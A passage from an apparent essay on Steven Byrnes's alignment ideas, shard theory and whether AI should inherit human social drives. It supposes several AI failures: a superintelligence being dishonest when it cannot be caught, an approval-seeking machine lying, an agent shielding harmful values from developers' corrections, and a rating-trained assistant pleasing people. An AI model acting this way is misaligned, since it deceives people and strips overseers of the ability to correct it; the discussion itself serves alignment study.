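The emotion vectors in language models suggest that the labeling is at least roughly feasible. It is harder to predict what the rewards would lead to. With Sympathy Reward alone, a powerful machine might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the machine care about people's wishes and take pride in respecting them. Byrnes doesn't know how strong each reward should be.

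Byrnes worries about whom the machine would sympathize with. People's inborn detectors respond to faces, gaits, voices and soft touch, but in many cases they don't determine whom someone will care about. Someone may ignore bees for years and then start to care about them after reading an essay or because their friends do. A machine could fail to sympathize with some people, or it could spend resources on the welfare of things that feel nothing. He leans towards detectors that respond only to people, so that animals would fare well to the extent that people wanted them to. That is easier to build, but animals' welfare would then depend on majority opinion, and majorities have often cared about too few beings.

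Byrnes also worries that decency may depend on the possibility of getting caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed, but a superintelligence might know that nobody could find out. One reason for hope is that people try to live up to Jesus or even a cartoon character, neither of whom they could deceive or brainwash into admiring them. Another is that Byrnes is hardly bothered when he annoys people by disagreeing in public, provided he is sure he is right, so pride in being honest seems to matter to him more than approval does. However, people tend to become unstable or behave badly when they have unchecked power or no company. Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew as someone who stayed sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years. Lee is a weak test, though, because, as Byrnes says, his power wasn't absolute.

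Byrnes concludes that some motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they formed in the right way. Someone might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire people who know about it. Byrnes trusts the second route more, because a machine that mainly wanted approval could get it by lying. He would like to give a machine an innate dislike of confusion, in the hope that it would come to take pride in being clear and honest with people. He writes of his favorite plan for using such a machine, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

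Giving a machine innate drives wouldn't settle how its values should change, either. If its gut reactions keep updating from a fixed signal of what is good, new technology will eventually create cases where the signal no longer matches what the designers meant. If the updating stops, the old reactions will lose their meaning as the machine's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes tentatively prefers to let the updating continue, as it does in people.

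### Values that protect themselves

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory implies that developers may not need to reproduce the original drives. According to the theory, reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to it. Over the years this produces many fairly simple parts, called shards, each of which steers a person toward something such as sweets, a friend or keeping promises. A person's values are the compromises among these shards. Shards also steer people away from experiences that would weaken those shards. Most people who have never tried heroin refuse it, even though it would be extremely rewarding, because they expect it to make them stop caring about what they care about now.

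If this is right, a machine needs the foresight to protect its values, but the values it starts with only have to be roughly right. For example, someone whose brain rewarded the sight of spiders instead of small furry animals would keep different pets but could still get along with everyone else. It also may not matter whether the values came from drives like hunger, from a childhood or from a trillion words of text.

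But self-protection requires some control over what one learns. People can refuse heroin because others have warned them and because nobody forces it on them. A model in training doesn't choose what it learns from, and its parameters change whether or not the change serves its values. Even when people choose their own experiences, their values still drift, often without their noticing.

Some values are also more likely than others to persist when an AI redesigns itself or builds a successor. A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* argued that an AI that wants more human lives will build successors that want the same. An AI that only objects to killing anyone itself might not pass this on, much as someone who hates picking up insects is happy for another person to do it. Byrnes replied that a sense of responsibility might carry over, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still being a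 bad friend. If the reader is right, a machine that redesigns itself could lose its objections to doing harm while still pursuing the same goals.

An agent would also protect harmful values, including from developers who tried to correct them. Under shard theory, developers therefore don't need to copy the whole process, but mistakes in the starting values do more harm. The theory also doesn't show that pretraining gives a model the right kind of values, because it describes how values form when an agent acts and gets rewarded, and a base model has only predicted text.

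### Whether leaving the drives out is a loss

Human drives also produce spite, bloodlust and the struggle for status, and Byrnes doesn't want to copy those. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests keeping the friend-or-enemy signal positive, so that the machine never finds anyone's suffering rewarding. Sympathy for a bully's victims would be enough reason for the machine to stand up to the bully, without any need for spite.

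He isn't sure that removing spite would be harmless. If the machine reads people's feelings by briefly simulating them, as he thinks people do, a machine incapable of spite might misread spiteful people. People who can't feel pain still recognize it in faces but underestimate it when the person in pain doesn't visibly react, so a machine without spite might miss the spite that people hide. He considers keeping spite very weak, or including it only during training.

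Status-seeking is harder to remove because it comes from Approval Reward. The circuit that makes people proud of their honesty also makes them want to impress others, and changing a sign wouldn't remove one while keeping the other.

Pretraining gives language models no innate drive for revenge or status, but they still learn to write poison-pen letters and to predict retaliation in bargaining games, from the same text that trains them to write condolences. Pretraining doesn't reproduce what keeps spite going in a person, who may lie awake planning revenge and feel pleased when it works, so a model's spite usually lasts only as long as it fits the text.

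That is an advantage, and post-training can reduce the imitated spite further, as it reduced the activity of Claude's "spiteful" vector. But a base model's kindness has no drive behind it either, so later training can weaken that too. Later training can also produce some of the behavior that the missing drives would have caused. When developers reward an assistant for high ratings, they train it to please people, which is the part of Approval Reward that Byrnes trusts least. Such an assistant might order the pill to get a high rating from the widower.
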